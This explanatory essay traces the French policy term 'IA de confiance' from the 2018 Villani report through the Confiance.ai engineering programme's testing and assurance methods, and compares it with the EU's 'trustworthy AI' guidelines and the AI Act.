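# Confiance.ai and the French idea of "IA de confiance"

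## From the Villani report to a national challenge, 2018 to 2020

"IA de confiance" is a term of French public policy that literally means "AI of trust", or "AI one can rely on" in ordinary English. French uses the same construction in *tiers de confiance*, a trusted third party used by two people who do not trust each other. The term does not specify who should trust the AI or on what grounds. This matters because from 2018 the French state funded a national challenge, and then the research programme Confiance.ai, so that people could trust AI systems. The state needs inspectors with legal powers if trust means that a rejected job applicant can find out whether software treated her fairly, but it needs engineers, test benches and standards if trust means that an aircraft maker may put a neural network in a cockpit.

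### Black boxes, audits and certificates

The difficulty comes from the way programmers now build much of their software. In classical programming, someone writes the rules by hand, and anyone who has the program can state which rule produced a given result. For example, a bank's program might refuse a loan because the applicant's income was below a threshold. A learned model has no such list of rules. In his government report, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani (2018) gave the example of sorting photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. To a computer, each photograph is a table of pixel values, and nobody can write rules that reliably turn such a table into "cat" or "dog". The programmer supplies many examples, and a training procedure adjusts hundreds of thousands or millions of numerical parameters until the answers come out right. Anyone can then observe the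 inputs and outputs, but with the methods available in 2018 nobody could follow one photograph through all those parameters and name the features that had decided its classification, which is why such a model is called a "black box". Some learned models, such as simple decision trees, are easier to explain, but they were generally less accurate than deep networks.

An audit examines a system, often one already in use, against legal, ethical or technical requirements. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or process meets set requirements, usually made before the product enters service. A critical system, such as a flight control or a train brake, is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Makers of critical software have traditionally written a specification and then tested or mathematically proved that the program meets it. This method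 is hard to apply to a learned model, because its designer trained it on examples and has no complete statement of the rules it follows.

### What Villani asked for

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the Villani report as advice on a French and European AI strategy, and a small team worked on it from September 2017 to March 2018. Its fifth part deals with ethics. The phrase "IA de confiance" does not appear in that part's sections on the black box and ethical design, where the nearest word is *défiance* (distrust).

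Villani had two reasons for wanting explanations. The first was the principle that nobody can justify a decision without an explanation, and a society should not accept unjustifiable decisions about a person's access to credit, work, housing, justice or health. The second was a prediction about public opinion. He listed cases that had already caused alarm: Google's advertising system was more likely to show women offers of lower-paid jobs, and crime-prediction software increased surveillance of poor African-American neighbourhoods. He warned that if the authorities were slow to respond, general distrust could hold back AI, including its beneficial uses. He gave no survey or precedent for this prediction, and it is the weaker of the two reasons, though probably the more relevant to a ministry of the economy.

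Neither explanations nor guarantees, however, would be available soon. Villani wrote that formal certification of machine learning, meaning a proof in advance of how a trained system will behave, was still a subject of research. He proposed checking systems after the fact instead. Hardly anyone could do this in 2018, because the methods were immature and companies could invoke trade secrets and the protection of personal data. He therefore recommended creating a sworn body of experts, entitled to inspect algorithms and databases and to test them by any means required. The auditors would serve courts and independent regulators, and would assist in cases brought to the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman for citizens' rights. They would be sworn because in many disputes a court would not accept an outsider's observations of a system as evidence.

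Villani's worked example is a recruitment site that may disfavour women. The auditors write many artificial CVs, giving women and men the same careers, and make sure that the set as a whole resembles the site's job seekers. They submit them all and compare the interview invitations or average salaries offered to each group. Some invented figures show why the number of CVs matters. Suppose that the site invites 30 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women. Even a fair site would produce a gap that wide by chance about one time in three with 100 CVs of each kind, but only about once in 400 with 1,000 of each. Auditors cannot enter thousands of applications by hand, so Villani suggested that the law might force the provider to open a special interface for artificial users. He also foresaw that a company might show inspectors a different version from the one in use, and recalled the carmakers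 who had programmed their vehicles to cheat in emissions tests.

The test does not examine how the system works internally, so it can show that the site treats women worse without showing why. That is often enough for a plaintiff but of little use to an engineer who has to repair the system. The test also covers only the factors the auditors thought to vary. Villani wanted others besides the state to do this work, so he asked for public support for associations and journalists who test algorithms. He also asked for a compulsory discrimination assessment before a system goes into use, modelled on the privacy assessments in European data protection law.

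All of this concerns what he called the algorithms of everyday life, the software that orders a news feed, guides a purchase or affects someone's chance of a loan. He set aside existential threats from AI as purely speculative.

### Macron's strategy and the place it gave to trust

The report appeared together with the president's own plan. On 29 March 2018, at a summit in the Collège de France in Paris, Emmanuel Macron announced that the state would invest more than 1.5 billion euros in AI during his five-year term. Nearly 400 million of this was for calls for projects and innovation challenges, according to Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l’intelligence artificielle*. Macron wanted to strengthen the research network and its supply of talent, open up data to help French AI champions emerge, finance projects in sectors from health to mobility, and frame a political and ethical debate. Cassard's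 account of these aims does not mention trust. Macron came closer to the subject in an interview with the magazine *Wired*, speaking as a citizen might: "I want to understand what is behind this algorithm" (quoted in Axios, *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy*, 2018). This is almost exactly Villani's concern.

The first phase of the strategy was mainly a research policy. In November 2018, *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (Ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2018) announced four preselected institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, with 100 million euros of state support to share. It also announced forty research chairs, a supercomputer, and a doubling of the number of new doctoral students supported each year, from 250 to 500. When the phase ended three years later, *France 2030* (Ministère de l’Économie, 2021) credited Villani's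 work with directly inspiring the plan.

In the November 2018 document, the Ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche divided the whole strategy into talent, diffusion of AI in the economy and society, and ethics. Under ethics it put the training of engineers, a planned international study group and French participation in talks at the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. It put the new national challenge on securing and certifying AI systems under diffusion, although the challenge had grown out of Villani's chapter on ethics.

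### The Grand Défi

The Conseil de l'innovation (Innovation Council), a new body of six ministers and six outside figures from business and research, chose two *grands défis*, or grand challenges, in AI at its first session on 18 July 2018. One was about medical diagnosis. The other, called the Grand Défi here, was about how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable.

The money came from the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie, a state fund created in January 2018. The government had endowed it with 10 billion euros, partly from selling shares in Engie and Renault and mostly in shares of EDF and Thales, and meant to spend only the yearly return, some 250 million, on innovation. Each of the two AI challenges had about 30 million euros over three years. (The third Programme d'investissements d'avenir, another state investment programme of those years, helped to pay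 for the research institutes.)

The Conseil de l'innovation (2018) had chosen a director by December 2018 but withheld his name until his employer released him. Inria (2019), the national computer science institute, dates the appointment of Julien Chiaroni to 1 March 2019. Until then he had been director of strategy and programmes at List, the digital technology institute of the atomic energy commission CEA. His official biography, published in April (Conseil de l'innovation, 2019), already links trust and AI in an industrial setting. It credits him with partnerships between research and industry on "confiance des IA" and on its implementation in embedded systems, the computers built into machines.

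On paper, the Grand Défi kept a great deal of the Villani report. Villani had asked the state to make autonomous systems more transparent and auditable by developing the capacity to observe, understand and audit them, and by investing massively in research on explainability. The Conseil de l'innovation (2018) adopted this sentence nearly word for word as the aim of the challenge, but replaced the investment in research with the development of approaches "démontrant le caractère explicable" of the systems (demonstrating that their workings can be explained). It also copied his three lines of research on explainability, which he had borrowed from DARPA, the American defence research agency.

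The Conseil de l'innovation put that sentence in a new context, though. It opened its case with cars, aircraft, trains, medical devices and operators of vital services, and with the strength of French firms and laboratories in critical software and formal proof. It wrote that trust in AI had to be developed as it had been for classical software. Decisions in justice and fair treatment were still on its list of concerns, but further down. The Council left out the sworn auditors, the associations and the journalists, and suggested Renault, PSA, Thales, Airbus, Atos, Siemens, Safran and Sigfox as partners. It put certification in the title four months after Villani had called formal certification a research subject, while conceding that formal proof for learning software was a difficult question.

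The government's choice of funding probably partly explains why the grand challenge left out the parts of Villani's programme that depended on legal powers, such as a corps of sworn inspectors. The Council's rules required a grand challenge to lead to a marketable product or service and to build on excellent French companies and laboratories. A corps of inspectors would have had nothing to sell, so it did not fit this form of funding, whatever its merits.

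### The argument for industry

Chiaroni made the fullest public case for the new emphasis in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d’intelligence artificielle* (March 2021), which divides the uses of AI by the consequences of failure. Search engines, recommendations and voice assistants call for ethical guarantees and transparency, but most of them put neither people nor property at much risk. He quoted the armed forces minister, who said in a speech at Saclay on 5 April 2019 that a machine's mistake about a game of go or a film for Sunday evening would at worst spoil the evening. Failures in a self-driving car, a pilot's assistant, a diagnostic aid or an industrial controller can be much more serious. For these "critical" applications he wanted guarantees of reliability, safety and availability, and certification where necessary. He called the goal "une IA de confiance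 pour l'industrie", so the phrase was in official use by March 2021 at the latest. The Council's presentation of the challenge in 2018 contains the noun *confiance* but not the expression. In a footnote, Chiaroni also applied the expression to the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, so he did not reserve it strictly for French policy.

He also moved the object of trust. An algorithm on its own cannot be certified in any useful sense, Chiaroni argued, because behaviour depends on the data, on the electronics that run the program and on the conditions of use, all of which may change over a product's life. Three tasks followed, which are the three parts of the Grand Défi:

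- **Technology.** Engineers need tools for designing such systems safely, from the preparation of data to the finished product. A well-documented design yields evidence along the way and so reduces the number of tests needed at the end. The Confiance.ai consortium took on this part.
- **Evaluation.** Someone has to choose the measures and run enough tests. Road trials alone cannot supply them, so much of the testing must take place in simulation, and then the simulator itself needs checking before a regulator can accept its results as proof.
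- **Standards.** Certification presupposes an agreed text to certify against. Chiaroni pointed to work under way at the International Organization for Standardization on terminology and risk management, and gave digital sovereignty as one of the motives for taking part.

The priorities had reversed since Villani's report. Chiaroni classed as not critical nearly all the everyday algorithms at the centre of Villani's ethics chapter. The two also wanted the same property checked for different people. Villani wanted auditors to test a program's *loyauté*, meaning that it does only what it is supposed to do, to benefit citizens dealing with companies. Chiaroni defined *contrôlabilité* as the guarantee that a system does what is expected of it and nothing else, for example by staying within its domain of use. This check would benefit the manufacturer or operator of a machine.

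There is a good argument for the change. Auditing after the fact suits decisions that are made by the thous
and that a court can reverse, but with a train brake the evidence would come only after an accident. Such systems need assurance before they are used, which Villani's sworn auditors could not have given. Chiaroni still included ethics. Responsible AI heads his list of requirements, with discrimination as the example, and he referred everyday uses to the 2016 law on digital affairs. But the provision he quoted applies to public administrations, which must disclose the rules behind their automated decisions. It does not help an applicant rejected by a private recruitment site, and none of the Grand Défi's three tasks provides for an inspector to whom she could complain.

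Ministers soon used the narrower sense too. When Cédric O, secretary of state for digital affairs, welcomed the progress of Confiance.ai, the French trade publication ActuIA reported his definition in English as "Trusted AI, i.e. AI for critical systems".

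## What Confiance.ai made the term mean in practice, 2021 to 2024

Cédric O reportedly defined "IA de confiance" as "AI for critical systems". This definition specifies where the AI is used, but not how an engineer should decide whether a particular neural network is fit for that use. From January 2021 to September 2024, the partners in Confiance.ai worked on how to make that decision, using problems from their own factories and design offices.

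### Partners, money and the France 2030 label

Nine companies and four research bodies founded the programme. The companies were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The research bodies were the CEA, Inria and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse and IRT SystemX at Saclay, near Paris. SystemX led the work. The founders included no regulator, consumer association or trade union, so the problems the programme worked on came mostly from people who would build, sell or operate the systems. The programme had 45 million euros for four years, 15 million of it from private sources.

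By October 2021 the partners had recruited eleven laboratories to work on scientific obstacles, mostly through doctoral theses, according to ActuIA's *The Confiance.ai program reveals its first significant results* (2021). The national testing laboratory LNE also joined, and by 2024 there were about fifty partners. They spent the first year surveying existing methods and tools, and the following years describing industrial cases, writing software and guides, and assembling a single method for machine-learning components. IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), the programme's closing white paper, acknowledges that they did not study generative AI. Some of their results still apply to it.

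The programme's France 2030 label is partly retrospective. In IRT SystemX's press release *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the partners described the programme as funded by France 2030, and Bruno Bonnell, the official in charge of that plan, dated the investment to 2021. But the government announced France 2030 only in October 2021, nine months after the programme had started. In *Stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), the Ministère de l’Économie credits an earlier scheme, the third Programme d'investissements d'avenir, with financing the launch of the Grand Défi. The Cour des comptes, France's state audit court, instead names the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). On either account, the initial funding predates France 2030. The programme probably acquired the label because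 France 2030 later absorbed older investment programmes, and because the office that runs the plan, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, already employed the director of the Grand Défi.

### How the partners turned trust into checks

*Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, a paper from the programme, gives the aim as "justified trust" in a system's ability to deliver its intended services. Someone must therefore be able to give reasons for trusting the system to do a particular job. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) separated trust from trustworthiness. Trust is partly subjective, because it is a person's willingness to rely on something. They defined trustworthiness, following a draft international standard, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The programme's engineers worked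 mainly on trustworthiness.

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) sets out the method, which runs from specifying a system's domain, through its data and algorithm, to evaluation and deployment. A case from Renault illustrates the method. Cameras on the production line photograph the welds on vehicle bodies, and Renault wants software to clear the good ones so that operators have fewer to inspect. The details below come mainly from *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a public competition that former partners built on the case in 2025.

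The engineers begin by choosing attributes, the properties that trust should depend on in this use. Mattioli and colleagues arranged the candidates as a tree with four main branches. The technical branch includes accuracy, robustness and security. The second covers interaction with people, such as usability and explainability. The third is ethics, which includes fairness, privacy and respect for the law, and the fourth covers outside parties such as auditors and certifiers. For the welds, the organisers chose the cost of errors, the handling of uncertainty, robustness, monitoring and explainability. They left out fairness and privacy, which is reasonable for software that inspects welds, so the ethics branch has little effect on the evaluation in cases like this.

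Next the engineers state the conditions of use, which they call the operational design domain. For the welds, image brightness must lie between 60 and 140 lumens, the seam may be rotated by up to 10 degrees either way, and the part may be 5 millimetres out of place. Vibration of the line may blur the image to varying degrees. The engineers don't have to show that the software works on every possible image. Outside these limits, it must return "unknown" and send the image to an operator.

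Each attribute then has to become a requirement. For robustness, Mattioli and colleagues defined a model *M* as locally robust at an input *x* if *M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every altered input *x*′ within a distance δ of *x*. In the weld case, a little extra blur should not change the model's output from "defective" to "sound".

Only 500 of the competition's 22,851 images show defects, so software that passed every weld would be 97.8 per cent accurate but miss every defect. The organisers therefore penalised a missed defect much more heavily than an "unknown", and more heavily still on critical seams. For example, with invented figures, if the penalty for a missed defect were 100 times that for an unnecessary inspection, the software should pass a weld only if the probability of a defect was below 1 per cent.

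The next step is testing, for which the CEA wrote AIMOS, a tool that alters inputs in ways that should have a predictable effect on the output. It generated pictures of the welds with varying focus and exposure, then ranked Renault's candidate models by how consistent their answers remained. AIMOS tests only selected alterations, so a good result supports a claim of robustness but doesn't prove it for every possible image.

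The partners then used assurance cases to show how the test results supported a conclusion. An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle each of them. For the weld inspector, the broad claim might be that the software is safe to use on a given seam. The narrower claims would be that it rarely passes a defective weld, that blur within the stated range does not change its answer, and that it recognises images outside its domain. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* explains that engineers need such an argument because AI lacks the long-established practices and standards they could otherwise rely on. The teams built the method into Capella, a tool for designing complex systems, so that engineers could develop the design and the argument together.

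Finally, someone has to monitor the system in service, because the argument holds only under the stated conditions. A lamp may fail or a camera may slip. The software must detect when images fall outside the domain and flag doubtful cases within it. For doubtful cases, the programme's catalogue includes Puncc, a library for conformal prediction. This technique uses examples with known answers to work out how wide a range of answers a model must give to include the right one at a chosen rate, say 99 per cent. If the range for a weld includes both "sound" and "defective", the operator should inspect the weld. The guarantee holds only on average, and it fails if new images stop resembling the examples.

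The partners also wanted to combine the attributes into one score, but had made less progress on this by 2023. Mattioli and colleagues conceded that trustworthiness cannot strictly be "measured", since there is no reference quantity to compare it with. They proposed scoring each attribute from 0 to 1 according to how well it satisfies a stakeholder, and then aggregating the scores. The usual weighted sum can hide a weakness in one attribute. To use invented scores, a system with 1 for robustness and 0 for explainability gets 0.5 under equal weights, the same as a system with 0.5 for both, although an engineer who needs both properties would reject the first. They therefore suggested the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to combinations of attributes. With two attributes, the result is the lower score plus the gap between the scores multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring attribute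 on its own. If that weight is 0.2, the first system gets 0.2 and the second still gets 0.5. Someone must still choose the weights, and a safety engineer and a production manager may choose differently. The team described this step as work in progress.

### What the tests found

Airbus supplied the case of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft, where a failure could be fatal. Researchers had trained 45 neural networks to recommend manoeuvres. AIMOS mirrored the situations, so an aircraft approaching from the left now came from the right, and checked whether the advice was mirrored too. The test is useful because nobody needs to know the best manoeuvre in advance. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, 42 of the networks were more than 95 per cent stable and the other three only 60 to 70 per cent. *CAISAR* (2022), a paper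 on the CEA's wider testing platform, describes the networks' sensitivity to the mirroring as low but noticeable.

The test clearly identified three bad networks, but it gives much less reason to trust the other 42. A network that is 95 per cent stable can still give inconsistent advice in one mirrored situation out of twenty, and a network that always recommended the wrong turn would pass if its errors were symmetrical. An assurance case for the drone would need other evidence that the advice is correct.

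The clearest case of a measured improvement that reached production comes from Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles in outdoor storage. The company had trained the counting model mostly on sunny daytime images, and the model did noticeably worse at night and in rain or snow. Retraining would have required many labelled pictures of bad conditions, which are hard to collect. The partners instead wrote NeuralDE, a library that removes raindrops and snowflakes from each image and converts night scenes into day scenes before the model receives them. The existing model can then work on images similar to those it was trained on.

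IRT SystemX reports that this halved the night-time counting error and brought precision above 98 per cent, and that Air Liquide put the library into production. If precision here means the share of bottles counted correctly, the error fell from under 4 per cent to under 2. Neither SystemX's brochure nor its press release gives the number of images tested. The software that repaints night scenes also needs testing, since it could in principle add or remove a bottle.

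In practice, "critical" covered more than the aircraft and train brakes with which officials had justified the programme. Its partners counted "business-critical" systems as well as safety-critical ones, so it could include cases like Air Liquide's stock count, where an error costs money but is unlikely to injure anyone. The distinction appears in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* and in the slides of Fabien Mangeant, the programme's former president and a senior Air Liquide executive (Mangeant (2025), in *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques*).

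### The strategy document of 8 November 2021

The government used the term in several senses when it presented the second phase of its AI strategy, ten months after the programme began. In their foreword, the ministers Bruno Le Maire, Cédric O and Frédérique Vidal defined IA de confiance as the technologies that would make it possible to evaluate, audit and certify algorithms, so that they would no longer be black boxes. Taken literally, this definition includes testing tools such as AIMOS but excludes the AI systems being tested, so a weld-inspection system that passed every check would not count as IA de confiance.

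Eighteen pages later, the Ministère de l'Économie wrote that the results of the systems themselves had to be correct, reliable, robust, safe, secure, interpretable, fair, ethical and respectful of sensitive data, because they could directly affect people's lives and autonomy. These requirements are much closer to Villani's concerns. The ministry also used the term to describe a market. It cited an estimate by the consultancy EY that 52 billion of the 80 billion euros of private investment in AI projects across nine industries in 2021 went to applications that needed trust.

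The spending plans follow the narrower sense of the term. The new money had three purposes: to validate in real conditions the security, safety and certification solutions that Confiance.ai developed, to set up shared platforms where companies could test and qualify AI software, and to build an industrial partnership with Germany. The ministry assigned nothing specifically to fairness or ethics, though it added that companies would need technical solutions to meet the coming European rules.

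The measure came to 226 million euros, but the ministry gave the public share as 111 million in its summary table and 80 million in the text, without explaining the difference. The table's figure does add up to the total, with 105 million of private and 10 million of European money. The same document also gives two figures for the contribution of the fourth Programme d'investissements d'avenir, 557 and 648 million, so officials may have combined different versions of the budget.

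Confiance.ai had a prominent place in this. A box headed "Grand défi « Confiance.ai »" applies the programme's name to the entire challenge and its 45 million euros, although the box's text correctly calls the programme the challenge's technological pillar. The ministry had evidently come to see the programme as the standard example of IA de confiance. It also planned further spending around the programme's results before the partners had delivered the first version of their software.

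That is good evidence of the programme's standing, but weaker evidence that it shaped the definition. The Innovation Council had already put securing and certifying AI in the title of the Grand Défi in 2018, and the idea of auditing AI goes back to Villani. By October 2021 the partners had assembled about 20 tools and methods, which is not much to base a national definition on. Chiaroni's article of March 2021, when the programme was two months old, already included the idea of a technical framework covering the whole chain from design onwards.

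According to the CEA paper *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), the organisation began its own programme on trusted AI and its industrial use in 2018, to reconcile AI development with established safety engineering. Chiaroni came to the Grand Défi from the CEA, which later became a founder of Confiance.ai. People who later ran or joined Confiance.ai were therefore already using the term in its engineering sense, and they may well have brought that sense with them.

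However, the term's meaning was not completely fixed. The ministers' two definitions differ, and *Premiers pas vers l’IA de Confiance*, by the industry association Hub France IA, describes a complex notion with multiple definitions. The partners could add procedure. In 2018 the Innovation Council had asked for certifiable AI but could not say what a certifier would examine. By 2024 the partners could offer a certifier a stated domain of use, test results and a written argument.

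### The audit court's findings and use in industry

The Cour des comptes reviewed the national strategy in November 2025 and placed Confiance.ai in its first phase, from 2018 to 2022. It credited the programme with putting more than a hundred software components online, at various levels of maturity. That same month, Mangeant counted more than 50 components, over 130 guides and methods, 13 industrial use cases and 85 scientific publications. The two may have counted components differently. One component, TADkit, combines more than ten methods to detect anomalies in measurements over time. IRT SystemX rates its technological maturity at level 3, which on the usual nine-point scale means an experimental proof of concept.

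The court criticized how the state had managed the work. Both AI grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and officials kept incomplete records of the funding and results. The government also launched the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first. It is therefore hard to tell from the state's own records what the public share of Confiance.ai's budget achieved.

The funding planned in November 2021 also shrank. The ministry had announced 265 million euros of public money for embedded AI, which runs inside devices, and either 111 or 80 million for IA de confiance. The final budget for both, together with energy-saving AI, was 221 million, more than a third less. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed 185 million of this and paid out 95 million. None of the seven schemes in the court's table is specifically for validating Confiance.ai's results. DeepGreen,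 an open-source project for embedded and trusted AI led by the CEA, is the closest to the promised platforms, and the court wrote that its real impact remained to be assessed.

The court nevertheless found real progress on trust. Its examples were mostly new, such as European testing facilities for AI in health and farming, and a ranking of language models adapted to French. It also included protection against disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks that use AI, which had not been among Confiance.ai's tasks. It cited a February 2025 survey in which 64 per cent of French respondents felt negatively about AI, compared with 54 per cent in Germany and 50 per cent in Italy. Bonnell had said in 2024 that the programme's research was helping to restore "a climate of trust and acceptability". The survey does not show such an effect, though tests for industrial engineers were unlikely to reach the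 general public.

Announcements about industrial use of the tools are easier to find than examples of it in factories. The firmest example is NeuralDE at Air Liquide. At Renault, the industry specialist Antoine Leblanc praised the programme's "turnkey tools" in 2022, according to ActuIA, and CEA-List wrote that the company planned to build AIMOS into its quality control. But Renault's quality managers had been reluctant to use AI at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially the critical ones. The partners responded with their first end-to-end evaluation of the method. In 2025 the competition's organisers still said that a human operator did the inspection, because of the legal responsibility for users' safety.

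Thales adopted the approach in its engineering methods. Its January 2026 white paper presented the company's own engineering lifecycle for critical systems and credited Confiance.ai with pioneering methods for developing trustworthy AI across industries (Thales, 2026). The French version, *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance* (2026), used the term for engineering in aerospace, defence and cybersecurity. In September 2024, the engineering school CentraleSupélec and IRT SystemX admitted the first 12 students to a specialised master's programme in "Intelligence Artificielle de Confiance", designed around needs that companies had expressed in Confiance.ai.

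## How the French term differs from the European Union's "trustworthy AI"

Confiance.ai's engineers used the term "trustworthy AI" in their English papers, and an English-speaking employer would probably read CentraleSupélec's degree in "Intelligence Artificielle de Confiance" as a degree in trustworthy AI. The European Union uses the same term, but its usage comes from a group writing about ethics, whose guidelines cover rejected job applicants as well as aircraft makers.

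### The guidelines of April 2019

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. They published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

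The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) states that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. Under the guidelines, each of these components is necessary but none is sufficient. Recruitment software that reliably rejected everyone over fifty would be technically robust, but it would be unethical and, in the EU, unlawful.

From these components the group derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines included a list of questions for developers, which volunteers tested between June and December 2019. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), followed in July 2020. Developers answer the questions about their own systems and don't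 have to show the answers to anyone outside. The group therefore asked for much more than Confiance.ai later did, but with much weaker means of checking compliance.

### What became law, and when

The AI Act of 2024 made part of this binding. Its purpose, according to Article 1, includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Recitals explain a law but create no duties, and Recital 27 refers to the HLEG guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles.

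The AI Act's duties depend on risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants and assisting surgical robots. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties cover most of the seven requirements in some form. The main exception is the environment, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary codes.

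None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Missing standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A maker that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management.

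The Act's requirements apply indirectly to most of the machines that Confiance.ai's partners build. Aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment have been in Section B of the Act's Annex I from the start. Their own safety laws govern them, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B as well. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this removes the Act's technical obligations for machinery. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules.

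Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to this delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and which keeps no record that would show why. They write that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The brake is clearly a critical system in the French sense, but the EU's main law on trustworthy AI no longer sets its technical requirements directly.

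### "Digne de confiance" and "de confiance"

In French, the EU's official expression is *IA digne de confiance*, "AI worthy of trust". In the French text of an April 2019 communication, the European Commission reasons that people must be able to trust AI if it is to serve them, so AI has to deserve that trust. The word *digne* implies that a system can fail to deserve trust even if many people rely on it.

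*De confiance* is looser than "trustworthy" because it can describe someone who is trusted, someone who deserves trust, or both. French health law lets a patient name a *personne de confiance*, who accompanies her and speaks for her if she can no longer speak for herself. That person holds the role because the patient chose them, and no one examines whether they deserve it. In everyday speech, though, *un garagiste de confiance* is a mechanic who won't cheat you.

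Writers don't keep the two terms apart either. Hub France IA calls the HLEG text guidelines "pour une IA de Confiance", as Chiaroni had done in his footnote. The European Commission's *Lignes directrices en matière d’éthique pour une IA digne de confiance* (2019), a machine-translated web page, at one point translates "trustworthy" as *fiables* ("reliable"). Conversely, IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* uses the EU's term to present Confiance.ai to English readers.

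The French government also denied that there was a gap. In November 2021 the Ministère de l'Économie described the Commission's efforts on *IA de confiance* as convergent with its own, citing the draft AI Act, planned changes to product liability, and the new machinery regulation. But it also treated the EU's rules as a source of demand for French testing tools, so its interest in them was partly commercial and may have differed from the Commission's.

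The best evidence against a sharp contrast is a 2022 study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* proposes seven principles for an "IA publique de confiance": human primacy, performance, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency, security, environmental sustainability and strategic autonomy. Here "de confiance" covers nearly everything in the HLEG's list, and the trust that matters is that of citizens dealing with public services.

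French authors also use *digne de confiance* for purposes very different from the HLEG's. In April 2023, the think tank Institut Montaigne published a note on AI that is "sûre et digne de confiance" (safe and trustworthy). The sequel, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), called for a national centre to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models, which Confiance.ai did not study. Its author, Milo Rignell, argued that evaluation gives a state a minimum safety net even where it has no strict rules.

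So the choice between the two phrases is weak evidence of what a French author means. The work of Confiance.ai's engineers shows the difference between the French and EU ideas more clearly.

### The seven requirements and Confiance.ai

| EU requirement | What it asks for | What Confiance.ai did |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, keep their rights and supervise the system | Touched it. The weld software passes doubtful images to an operator |
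| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reproducible, and has a fallback plan | Gave methods. This was the centre of its work |
| Privacy and data governance | The maker protects personal data and controls the quality of all data | Gave methods for data quality, and listed privacy as a possible attribute |
| Transparency | Decisions are traceable and explained to suit the audience, and people know they are dealing with AI | Gave methods for documenting and explaining systems, mainly to engineers |
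| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone | Touched it. Fairness is in the tree of attributes, but had no role in the weld evaluation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | AI benefits everyone, including future generations | Largely left it aside |
| Accountability | Outsiders can audit the system, someone answers for it, and people who are harmed have redress | Gave methods for auditability, through assurance cases, and left redress aside |

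Several of the requirements have a part that engineers can test on the system and a part that concerns people outside it. Confiance.ai usually addressed the first part. For instance, an assurance case helps an auditor, but a person harmed by the product still needs a court or a regulator.

The state addressed some of the programme's gaps elsewhere. The Ministère de l'Économie dealt with the environment under a separate label, *IA frugale*, and planned 120 million euros for demonstration projects, 80 million of it public. Its research programme of 134 million euros, also funded separately from IA de confiance, included work on limiting bias and protecting sensitive data. But it placed that work under "IA de confiance dans les systèmes critiques et complexes", so even there the setting was industrial.

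### A weld and a loan

To take an invented example, suppose a bank's credit-scoring model assesses 2,000 applicants who would all repay a loan, 1,000 from each of two districts. The model refuses 100 from the first district and 250 from the second. An engineer then changes each applicant's stated income by a few euros, as AIMOS changes the focus of a photograph, and every decision stays the same. The model passes this robustness test, even though a reliable borrower from the second district is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one from the first.

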